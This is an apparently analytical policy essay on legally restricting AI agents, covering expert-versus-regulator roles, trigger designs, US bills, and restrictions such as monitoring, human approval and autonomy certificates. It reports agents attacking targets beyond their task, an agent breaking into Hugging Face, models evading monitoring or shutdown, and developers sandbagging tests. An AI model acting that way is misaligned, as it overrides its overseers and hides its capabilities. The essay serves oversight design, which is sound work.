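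An expert opinion can be legally required without being binding, as a dispute about progesterone, a hormone given to livestock, shows. EU law on drug residues in food called for a single scientific judgement of the highest quality, according to the International Law Group's *Public Health*. The EMA's veterinary committee recommended listing progesterone among the substances that need no residue limit. The Commission also consulted another scientific committee and did not act on the recommendation in time, and a lower EU court held the EU liable for the delay. In 2005 the Court of Justice faulted that judgment because, according to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the lower court had relied on the veterinary committee's opinion alone and had not explained why the Commission had to follow it when other sources disagreed.

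### Findings that bind on the science

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides whether to place a drug in one of five schedules, which determine who may make, prescribe or possess it. Before the DEA can start proceedings to schedule a drug permanently, section 811(b) of the Controlled Substances Act requires it to request a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services. The department considers, among other things, the drug's pharmacological effects, its risk to public health and how readily people become dependent on it. Its recommendations bind the DEA on scientific and medical matters. If the department recommends against scheduling the drug, the DEA may not schedule it. If the department recommends scheduling, the DEA must still weigh the rest of the evidence, including patterns of abuse, and offer a hearing before it decides.

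The department's refusal therefore works as a veto. In 2017 the department recommended the strictest schedule for two chemicals in kratom, a plant that some people use as a stimulant or to ease opioid withdrawal. A senior health official withdrew the recommendation in August 2018 because he considered the evidence too weak, and the DEA could not use it to impose permanent control.

Scientific questions are harder to separate from other questions than the statute suggests. In August 2023 the health department recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I, for drugs with no accepted medical use, to the less restrictive Schedule III. The DEA had long applied its own test for accepted medical use, even though that looks like a medical question, and the health department had used a different one. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settled the disagreement in April 2024, advising that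 the DEA's test was too narrow. It also advised that the health department's scientific findings bind the DEA until formal rulemaking begins, and that the DEA owes them significant deference after that. The recommendation to use Schedule III was not binding.

This arrangement might appeal to someone drafting an AI law, since a regulator could not dispute that an agent had taken over a test network but could still decide how to respond. But copying the veto from section 811(b) would be a mistake, because it would give the most legal force to a report that an agent could not do something, which is the weakest kind of AI test result. It would make more sense to bind the regulator when an agent verifiably succeeds and to treat a failure as advice.

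### When the expert's approval is the decision

Certification by private bodies removes most of the separation between assessment and decision. To sell a riskier medical device in the EU, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company designated by a member state. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. TÜV Rheinland, one of the largest, certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which turned out in 2010 to have been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced inspections or examine devices. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory.

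American aviation law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate testing, inspection and even the issuing of certificates to private persons. A large manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA itself certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but it relied heavily on the findings of Boeing's unit.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, based on the reading of a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, and the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

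In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation that concluded in 2020. Congress still let manufacturers' employees do this work, but it required the FAA to approve each of them and made interfering with their work punishable. It could hardly have ended this delegation quickly, since manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the aircraft best. A government that wanted to certify AI agents would face the same shortage of staff and the same temptation to let developers' testing teams certify on its behalf.

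### Adult guardianship and the limits of the comparison

Unlike the regimes above, which regulate products, adult guardianship regulates a person who acts for himself. It is closer to restricting AI agents in one way, because a judge can limit some of the person's activities and leave the others alone. A clinician examines what the person can understand and do, and a court decides whether to appoint a guardian and what powers to grant. A 2017 model law that several American states have adopted or drawn on requires clear and convincing evidence that the person can't meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care, even with support. The court must also find that no less restrictive alternative would work, and it may give the guardian only the powers that the person's limitations make necessary.

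Suppose a retired accountant with early dementia cooks, shops and chooses her own doctor, but has sent $40,000 to callers who claimed to work for her bank. A psychologist reports that she does not recognise such requests as fraud, even after someone explains it to her. The judge still decides the remedy, and could hand all her affairs to her son or only require a second signature on transfers above $500. The narrower order resembles a limit on an AI agent's permissions, or a permit that restricts a driverless car to certain streets.

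Guardianship, however, restricts people because they are capable of too little, while a hacking agent is a worry because it may be capable of too much. A failed test therefore supports restricting the accountant but leaving the agent alone, since success is what would support restricting the agent. The accountant might have failed because of an infection, poor hearing or a bad night, which is one reason the law requires trying support first. A person who recovers can ask the court to end the guardianship, but an agent that improves gives the regulator a reason to tighten the limit, unless its safeguards or its potential victims' defences have improved as well.

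The comparison works better for propensity. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack a target outside its task. An agent that can't tell when it has permission has too little judgement in much the same sense as the accountant, and requiring a human to approve certain actions is a similar remedy. But the presumption in favour of the mildest limit comes from the accountant's right to run her own life. A developer may well deserve protection from needlessly broad orders, but for other reasons, such as the harm to its business and its customers.

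### Arguments for separation

Supporters of separation argue that no test can establish how much risk is acceptable, so the people who run the tests have no special claim to decide it. The ozone dispute supports this argument. The EPA and its committee agreed that ozone was harmful at 0.08 ppm but disagreed about what to do below that level, where the evidence was weak. The D.C. Circuit observed that choosing an "adequate" margin of safety for asthmatics necessarily involves policy judgement. Yet the case also shows that an agency can benefit from blurring the line between science and policy. The EPA referred generally to uncertainty below 0.075 ppm and never made a specific scientific finding about 0.070 ppm. The court accepted this because the committee had been just as vague. The argument therefore justifies separating the two roles only where the experts distinguish their scientific findings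 from their policy judgements in writing.

Accountability is a second reason. In the Pfizer case, the court pointed out that the Commission is under the European Parliament's political control, while the members of a scientific committee have no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. Segnana quotes with approval the court's statement that "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." This view is harder to defend for EU medicines. If the Commission adopts nearly every opinion it receives, the accountable body is seldom the one that made the judgement, and a voter who dislikes the result can't do much about either body. Separation does provide legal accountability there, because a company that loses knows whom to sue, and one institution has to defend the whole decision.

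Separation may also protect the science, because if a finding automatically produces a ban, everyone with money at stake has a reason to pressure the people who make the finding. The survey of Boeing's certification staff suggests that they do feel that pressure, particularly when their employer has money at stake. But advisers without the power to decide can face pressure too. The EPA's leadership dismissed every member of CASAC in 2021, and the next administration dismissed the members again in January 2025. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to explain any disagreement with the committee, but both times the agency changed the committee instead. Whether experts can report freely seems to depend at least as much on who may appoint, pay and remove them as on whether their reports are binding.

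### Arguments against separation

The most practical objection is that two bodies working in turn take longer than one. President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's status in October 2022. The health department made its recommendation in August 2023, the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, and the hearing planned for January 2025 did not take place. This delay is tolerable for a plant that people have used for thousands of years, but an AI model can change materially in weeks, as Mythos Preview did.

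Congress partly addressed this problem in drug law by allowing the DEA to act before the full evaluation when a new drug presents an imminent hazard. The DEA can place the substance in Schedule I for two years, with a possible one-year extension. It must notify the health department and consider its comments, and permanent control still requires the evaluation. In 2018, the DEA used this power against the whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, which traffickers had been altering slightly to evade the schedules. A mistaken order under this power can last for years before scientists complete their evaluation.

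Critics also object that separating assessment from decision invites politicians to override expert advice. In the ozone case, for example, the EPA was also setting a second limit to protect crops and forests. CASAC unanimously advised against reusing the limit for human health, and all but one member of its panel favoured a separate standard that would add up exposure over a growing season. The EPA agreed that a seasonal measure was the most biologically relevant, but adopted the health limit anyway. The *Washington Post* reported that President George W. Bush had intervened personally. In 2013, more than five years later, the D.C. Circuit sent this part of the rule back because the EPA had never determined what level of protection plants required.

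Merging the roles would not necessarily have prevented this, because a president with the power to overrule an agency can do so whether it employs the scientists or only consults them. Staff and leadership also disagree within the FDA, often enough that the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* proposes ways to improve how the agency handles these disagreements. Separation did make the ozone override easier to see. The committee had put its advice in writing and the EPA had to publish a reason for rejecting it, so the states and environmental groups that sued could show the judges exactly where the two disagreed.

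## When a finding should trigger a restriction

A law that sets out who assesses an AI agent and who decides whether to restrict it must also specify which findings permit or require a restriction. A trigger is a finding or event that permits or requires one, and there are four main kinds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as taking over a specified test network without human help. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, given the agent's safeguards and the people likely to misuse it. A safety-case trigger restricts the agent unless its developer produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe enough for a stated use. An incident trigger applies once something has gone wrong.

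### Four triggers and one agent

Mender, the fictional coding agent, took over a copy of a company network in 18 of 50 runs with its filters off. Suppose its developer, Harrow, has since built much stronger filters, and Harrow's testers have failed to get past them in 100 attempts. The national cyber agency still expects 20 serious attempts at misuse a month, and its best guess is that 1% of them would get past the new filters.

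A law that restricts any agent that has taken over the test network would restrict Mender despite its new filters, because the evaluator switches them off for the test. Switching them off makes sense if someone might steal the model or find a way around the filters, but it also means that Harrow gets no legal benefit from building better ones.

Suppose the law instead sets a risk threshold of one expected break-in a year. The agency expects 240 attempts a year, of which 1% get past the filters, and 36% of those succeed. That gives 0.86 expected break-ins, so Mender stays on sale. If 2% of attempts got past the filters, the figure would be 1.7 and the agency would restrict Mender. The outcome therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point in a rate that nobody has measured well.

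Under a safety-case trigger, the restriction would apply until Harrow showed that Mender stays below one break-in a year. A hundred blocked attempts would not be enough, because by the same arithmetic that applies to failed hacking runs, they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, or about two and a half break-ins a year. Harrow would need 258 blocked attempts in a row to get the upper limit below one, and the attempts would have to resemble what real attackers do.

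An incident trigger does not restrict Mender yet, because no incident has occurred. But with 0.86 break-ins expected a year, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 58%. A break-in would trigger a restriction on an agent that the risk threshold had cleared, even though the agency had expected about one a year.

| Trigger | What it depends on | Result for Mender |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Success in a test with the filters off | Restrict |
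| Risk threshold | Best estimate of harm with the filters on | Leave alone |
| Safety case | Harrow's proof that the harm stays below the limit | Restrict until Harrow tests the filters more |
| Incident | Harm or loss of control that has already occurred | Leave alone until the first break-in |

The triggers lead to different decisions because nobody knows how well the filters work, and each trigger puts the burden of that doubt on someone different. Under a safety-case trigger, Harrow has to run more tests or lose sales. Under an incident trigger, the restriction comes only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable when the victim is a small firm that loses a week's work, but not when the agent might help someone release a virus.

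### How the bills before Congress word their triggers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, uses a risk threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* rounds these figures to "50+" and "$1B+".) The harm must also come about by one of three routes:

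- The model gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending".

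These definitions set a minimum size for the harm but not how likely or how soon it must be. Officials could therefore disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on AISI's unmonitored Zero Energy range, with the model's safeguards off, met the definition. The harm must also come from a "single incident." If Mender let attackers into 10,000 small firms at a cost of $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but each break-in would fall far below the threshold. A court might or might not treat linked break-ins as one incident.

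The FRONTIER Act also has a broader standard. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess them. The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model fails that standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's own finding includes no comparison with benefits, and the Secretary may decline to act on a referral.

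Anthropic's draft bill has nearly the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report from October 2026, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk, with the same cut-offs for casualties and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. On that description, the draft would not cover a model that helped someone build a chemical weapon, though the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

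*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the June 2026 policy paper behind the draft, comes closer to a safety-case trigger. It lists four violations that could justify fines or a ban on releasing further models. Three concern the quality of the evidence: missing reports or evaluations, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a stake in the result, and an evaluator who had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards active. A developer could therefore face a restriction because nobody had properly checked whether its model was dangerous.

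Some senators have discussed going further by letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such proof would still fall short of a full safety case, because a company can take every reasonable step and still have an unsafe model.

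Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, these incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports that an incident is also covered if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or a model hides its actions from monitoring, even if no harm results.

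Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. Lawmakers have a good reason to exclude tests, since evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them, but it would make more sense to exclude only incidents that stay inside the test. An exclusion based on where an incident started also excludes incidents that spread from a test to someone else's computers.

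The FRONTIER Act's list of "critical safety incidents" is better on this point. It includes theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. None of these has to harm anyone to count. Only the deception category excludes incidents that occur during tests. But these incidents lead to a report within 72 hours and perhaps an extra assessment, while a restriction still requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

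The clearest example of a capability trigger is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing coding agents arguably meet the first criterion, so the bill's scope depends heavily on whether meeting one criterion is enough.

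None of these bills has become law, and their wording may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte.

### Why training compute is only a filter

Most of these bills also contain a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. In the FRONTIER Act, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The threshold determines which models the law covers. Crossing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous or lead to an emergency order.

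Compute is useful for deciding which models a law covers because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the hardware used. But it is a poor basis for a restriction because models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might be unable to complete any hacking test, while a more efficient one trained with 9 × 10^25 might take over a defended network. The FRONTIER Act would cover only the first model, and would give the Secretary no reason to restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) accordingly calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement.

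The second model falls into a gap in the FRONTIER Act. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller models that had become dangerous. Anthropic proposes a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for developers whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It concedes that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. But with a capability threshold, someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law required testing it.

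Other bills use compute in a similar way. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which systems the government must test before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The superintelligence ban is the exception. Under it, nobody could train or modify any system above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During that pause, the restrictions would depend on compute alone, which makes sense only if one thinks nobody can yet tell safe large models from dangerous ones.

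### How likely the harm must be

Lawmakers who have defined the harm still need a probability at which to act. A simple rule is to restrict when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of restricting. As an invented example, suppose an agent might cause $1 billion in harm over the next year, and a restriction would prevent this but cost $50 million in lost sales and useful work. Under this rule, lawmakers would restrict the agent if the probability of the harm exceeded 5%, which is $50 million divided by $1 billion.

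Before any test, officials put the probability of the harm at 2%. The expected harm is $20 million, so they do not restrict the agent. They then order a test that is positive for 80% of dangerous agents (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). A dangerous agent is one that would cause the harm if unrestricted.

Imagine 1,000 agents like this one. Twenty are dangerous, and 16 of them test positive. The other 980 are harmless, but 98 of them test positive too. That makes 114 positive results, of which 16, or about 14%, come from dangerous agents. In symbols:

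P(dangerous | positive) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

The expected harm after a positive result is therefore about $140 million, so the officials should restrict the agent. After a negative result, the probability falls to 4 in 886, or about 0.5%, so they should not restrict it.

Six out of seven of these restrictions would fall on harmless agents, and the companies affected would feel badly treated. The rule's benefits would still exceed its costs, because restricting all 114 agents costs $5.7 billion and prevents $16 billion in harm. A law built on this rule should probably make restrictions easy to lift, since most would turn out to be unnecessary.

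The result depends heavily on both the starting estimate and the cost of the restriction. An official who starts at 0.5% instead of 2% reaches only 3.9% after the same positive test, and so does not restrict the agent. If requiring human approval for certain actions cost $5 million and prevented the harm equally well, the cut-off would be 0.5%, and an official who started at 2% would impose this requirement even without a test.

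Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence for real agents. Measuring a test's sensitivity would require a set of agents known to have caused catastrophic harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents that leading labs have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the sensitivity remains a guess. The rule also requires officials to put a price on deaths, which the bills avoid by listing deaths and damage as alternatives. The rule is mainly useful for making officials state their estimates, so that critics can see which number to dispute.

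### Capabilities that are already available elsewhere

Developers often object that restricting a model achieves nothing if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. They argue that what should count is marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen without it. The decision rule partly supports this objection, because a restriction is worth only the harm it prevents. If attackers who lost access to the agent could do 80% of the same damage with a rival product, the restriction would prevent $200 million in harm instead of $1 billion, and the cut-off would rise from 5% to 25%. A positive test, which brings the probability to 14%, would then no longer justify a restriction.

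Every developer can argue that restricting its agent would prevent no harm because attackers would use another developer's. Suppose two agents are equally capable and either would serve an attacker. A regulator that considers them one at a time would restrict neither, because restricting only one prevents nothing. Yet restricting both would prevent an expected $140 million in harm at a cost of $100 million. The regulator should therefore compare an agent with the sources that would remain available after the regulator had restricted every agent within its power.

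The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already public. The part of the same definition that covers weapons is less clear, because it requires assistance "that is not publicly available" without ruling out foundation models as a public source. A developer could argue that help from a rival's free model is publicly available, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that argument.

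The exclusion also covers only information, so it matters less for agents than for chatbots. A hacking manual may be widely available, but an agent that does the hacking saves the attacker weeks of work and years of training. The bill's cyberattack route also has no condition about public availability.

The objection is strongest when someone outside the regulator's reach has released an equivalent model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies. Restricting the first model to gain an ability may still provide time before others catch up, but that time can be short. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones.

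### Should a test result restrict an agent automatically?

If lawmakers can define a threshold, they could also let the restriction follow from the test result without anyone having to decide. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Lawmakers can set the threshold in advance.
2. Tests can show whether an agent has crossed it.
3. Test scores stay informative once they carry penalties.
4. Leaving the decision to an official works worse.

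Setting a threshold in advance is easier than keeping it up to date. A law from April 2026 might have restricted any model that could take over The Last Ones. By December, two models had beaten the much harder Zero Energy range, and the April threshold would have restricted most leading models, including the ones that companies use to find holes in their own defences. Someone would have to keep raising the threshold, and Congress is slow. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a joint resolution to change its compute threshold, according to Biometric Update. An agency could act faster, but that would bring back the discretion that automatic triggers were supposed to remove. That discretion would be safer if the agency set the threshold before the tests, because it wouldn't yet know which companies the threshold would affect.

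Tests can show that an agent has crossed a capability threshold, since a genuine success is good evidence of the capability. But no test measures whether a model poses a material risk to more than 50 people, so an automatic rule can't use the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. It has to use capability thresholds, which ignore safeguards, as happened with Mender. Lawmakers could partly fix this by requiring a second test with the filters on. If testers still get the agent to break into the network, that success is also good evidence, and anyone can verify it from the log.

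The weakest of the four premises is that scores stay informative once they carry penalties. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a test score as a system's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise, with the noise divided by the test's validity. When validity halves, the variance from noise quadruples. Validity falls as systems master the easier tasks, or as the tasks leak into training data and developers optimise for them. Esposito and Zhang worry mainly about inflated scores, because developers usually want to look capable. A penalty for capability reverses that incentive, so the bias would presumably become negative.

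A developer that wants a low score has little need to cheat. If an agent succeeds in 7% of attempts, the chance of seeing no success is about 80% in three runs but under 2% in 59. The developer could also set a low token budget, use a poor scaffold or hire a lenient evaluator. It might train the model to underperform, though more people would have to keep that secret. The easiest option is not to test at all, since a restriction is triggered only by a finding.

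Suppose these tactics reduce the test's sensitivity in the invented example from 80% to 30%. A negative result then lowers the probability of harm only from 2% to 1.6%, and a positive result raises it to 5.8%, barely above the cut-off. Officials would learn little from either result, and developers that tested honestly would receive a larger share of the restrictions.

A law can fix the number of runs and the token budget, and penalise a missing test as heavily as a bad result. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would make it harder for developers to choose a lenient one. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the test tasks secret while publishing the procedures. Secrecy protects the test, but a company facing a ban will want to see the tasks its agent completed, and a judge may well agree that it should. A workable compromise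 would be to let the company's experts inspect the tasks under a confidentiality order and then retire them.

The case against official discretion draws on the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) recounts that Commerce acted within days of the model's public release, citing reports that users could override its guardrails. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Department of War. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step toward objective standards for reviewing models, which means the order preceded the standards.

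That is a strong argument against discretion without standards, but an automatic rule would not necessarily do better. A rule about taking over test networks would not have covered a flaw in a model's guardrails, while officials can respond to dangers that nobody wrote into a statute. A law can also limit discretion without abolishing it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to put the facts and reasons for an order in writing. Anthropic offers a stricter option called "cabined discretion", under which an agency could act only on the four listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. This protects companies from a hostile official, but it prevents the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and its evaluator have missed.

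The evidence best supports a partly automatic trigger. When testers verify that an agent has crossed a capability threshold with its safeguards on, the law could immediately impose a narrow restriction and give an official a few weeks to extend, change or lift it. A failed test would not automatically lead to any outcome, especially permission. This trigger would force the government to make a decision, which the FRONTIER Act's mandatory referral does not do.

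Lawmakers must then make a serious choice about what happens if the official misses the deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would generally require developers to adopt the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government failed to finish in time. That clause protects companies from an agency that delays out of caution or neglect, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the agency had too few testers.

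## What a restriction can limit and whether it can be enforced

An official who restricts an agent must choose what to limit, and mild restrictions are often harder to check than severe ones. Anyone can check a sales ban by trying to buy the agent, but it is much harder to find out whether 200,000 programmers really read what the agent asks them to approve.

The official must also address the order to someone who can carry it out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of companies behind many AI products. One company trains the model, others adapt it to a particular purpose, and a business such as a bank uses the result, but nobody controls the whole chain. The company that trained the model doesn't know how others will use it, and the bank may not know the model's weaknesses.

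### The restrictions, from mild to severe

| Restriction | Who carries it out | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or customer | Stage a violation and time the response |
| Human approval of listed actions | Developer builds the approval step, customer approves | Slip harmful requests in among the ordinary ones |
| Removal of tools or network access | Whoever runs the software around the model | Try to connect from inside the agent's environment |
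| Limits on running time or copies | Developer or cloud company | Compare computing records with bills |
| Approved users only | Developer | Audit accounts, or apply under a false identity |
| Suspension | Developer | Try to use the agent |
| Recall | Everyone who holds a copy | Inspect the known holders |
| Limits on internal use or training | Developer | Inspect the site and its computing records, interview staff |

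Under monitoring, the agent keeps all its tools and permissions while a person or another program watches what it does. This helps only if someone responds in time, so an order should state who must respond to an alarm and how quickly. The EU's AI Act is weak here because, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that uses a high-risk system need only observe it and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. A regulator could go further and hold drills in which an agent does something forbidden but harmless and inspectors time how long anyone takes to notice.

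The regulator required Mender, the invented coding agent, to get human approval before it connects to a machine outside the customer's network. Harrow has to build the approval step, but the customer's programmers have to review the requests. If Mender asks 300 times a day, a programmer who spends two seconds on each request approves them all in ten minutes, and the log shows perfect compliance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes this rubber-stamping as an open problem and adds that an agent may not reliably know which actions are important enough to need approval. A fixed list of actions that need approval avoids that difficulty if software outside the model enforces it. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treats an automated reply as permission, which is a good reason not to leave enforcement to the agent.

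Taking a tool away is more reliable, since the agent doesn't have to cooperate. Harrow can remove the web browser from its own product, but some customers may reach the underlying model through an API, which lets their own software use it. Those customers can attach another browser in an afternoon. The order would have to bind them too, or forbid Harrow from selling them API access.

Limits on running time and the number of copies reduce how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes. They have to apply together, because ten copies can do as much in a day as one copy in ten days, at least on work that divides easily. A limit on a single session is easy to evade if the agent saves its notes and a new session continues from them. It would make more sense to cap each customer's total computing time, which the developer or cloud company already measures for billing.

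A rule that limits an agent to approved users keeps other people out, but it doesn't help when someone else gets an approved customer's password or when the agent causes harm its user didn't want. The nationality limit in the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 was a rule of this kind.

Suspension is the easiest restriction to verify when the agent runs on the developer's own computers, but it also cuts off every harmless user and may come too late or at a bad moment. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic kill switch works only if its designers foresaw the events that should trigger it. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and the agent may already have done something irreversible. If Mender stops halfway through moving a customer's database, the customer may have two incomplete copies, neither of which works.

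A recall extends to copies that customers keep on their own computers. Harrow can demand that customers delete Mender, and they can sign a statement saying they did, but no inspector can prove that no copies remain.

Limits on internal use or training are the most severe because they restrict the developer's own work. No outside customer would notice a breach, so a regulator would need access to the building, the computing records and the staff, as well as inspectors who understand what they find. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that do much besides enforcement. It paid senior technical staff about $52,000 to $109,000, while METR, the nonprofit evaluator, offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000.

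### Autonomy levels and certificates

Instead of listing restrictions one by one, a regulator could assign an agent an overall level of autonomy. Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. ARC itself adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose, which depend on the user's role:

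| Level | User's role | What Mender would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Act only on the programmer's commands |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and hand over on request |
| 3 | Consultant | Lead the work, but ask the programmer for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Ask only when it is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Work alone while the programmer watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

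Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can design a very capable agent to work at level 1.

One proposal is to record an agent's level of autonomy in an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the maximum level at which the agent can operate with a given model, prompts and tools, in a given environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues only that the agent will stay at or below a certain level. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A certificate would be binding only if a law penalised people who ran an agent without one or above the certified level.

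To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest giving it a set of tasks with a helper, human or AI, available. The evaluator sets a pass mark, such as 80% of the tasks. An agent that passes without help is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with the helper answering its requests for approval, as at level 4. The helper offers more help in each later round until the agent passes. If Mender completes 60% of the tasks alone and 85% with approvals, it is a level 4 agent.

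This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but a legal limit depends on whether the agent waits for that help. Mender might fail 40% of the tasks because it deletes files it should have kept. It would then clearly need a human, but nothing would make it wait for one. A better test for a binding limit would leave every request for approval unanswered and check whether Mender goes ahead anyway. Going ahead even once would disprove the claimed level. If Mender never does, that is weaker evidence that the claimed level is correct, for the same reasons that a clean record in a propensity test is weak evidence.

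Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, suggest a check that takes fewer resources and doesn't require running the agent. They score the orchestration code, the software that runs the AI system, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step, but object that it misses how users and agents interact. Their objection is fair when inspection is used to judge an agent's level of autonomy. But if an order requires a fixed approval step outside the model, reading the code may be the best way to confirm that the step exists.

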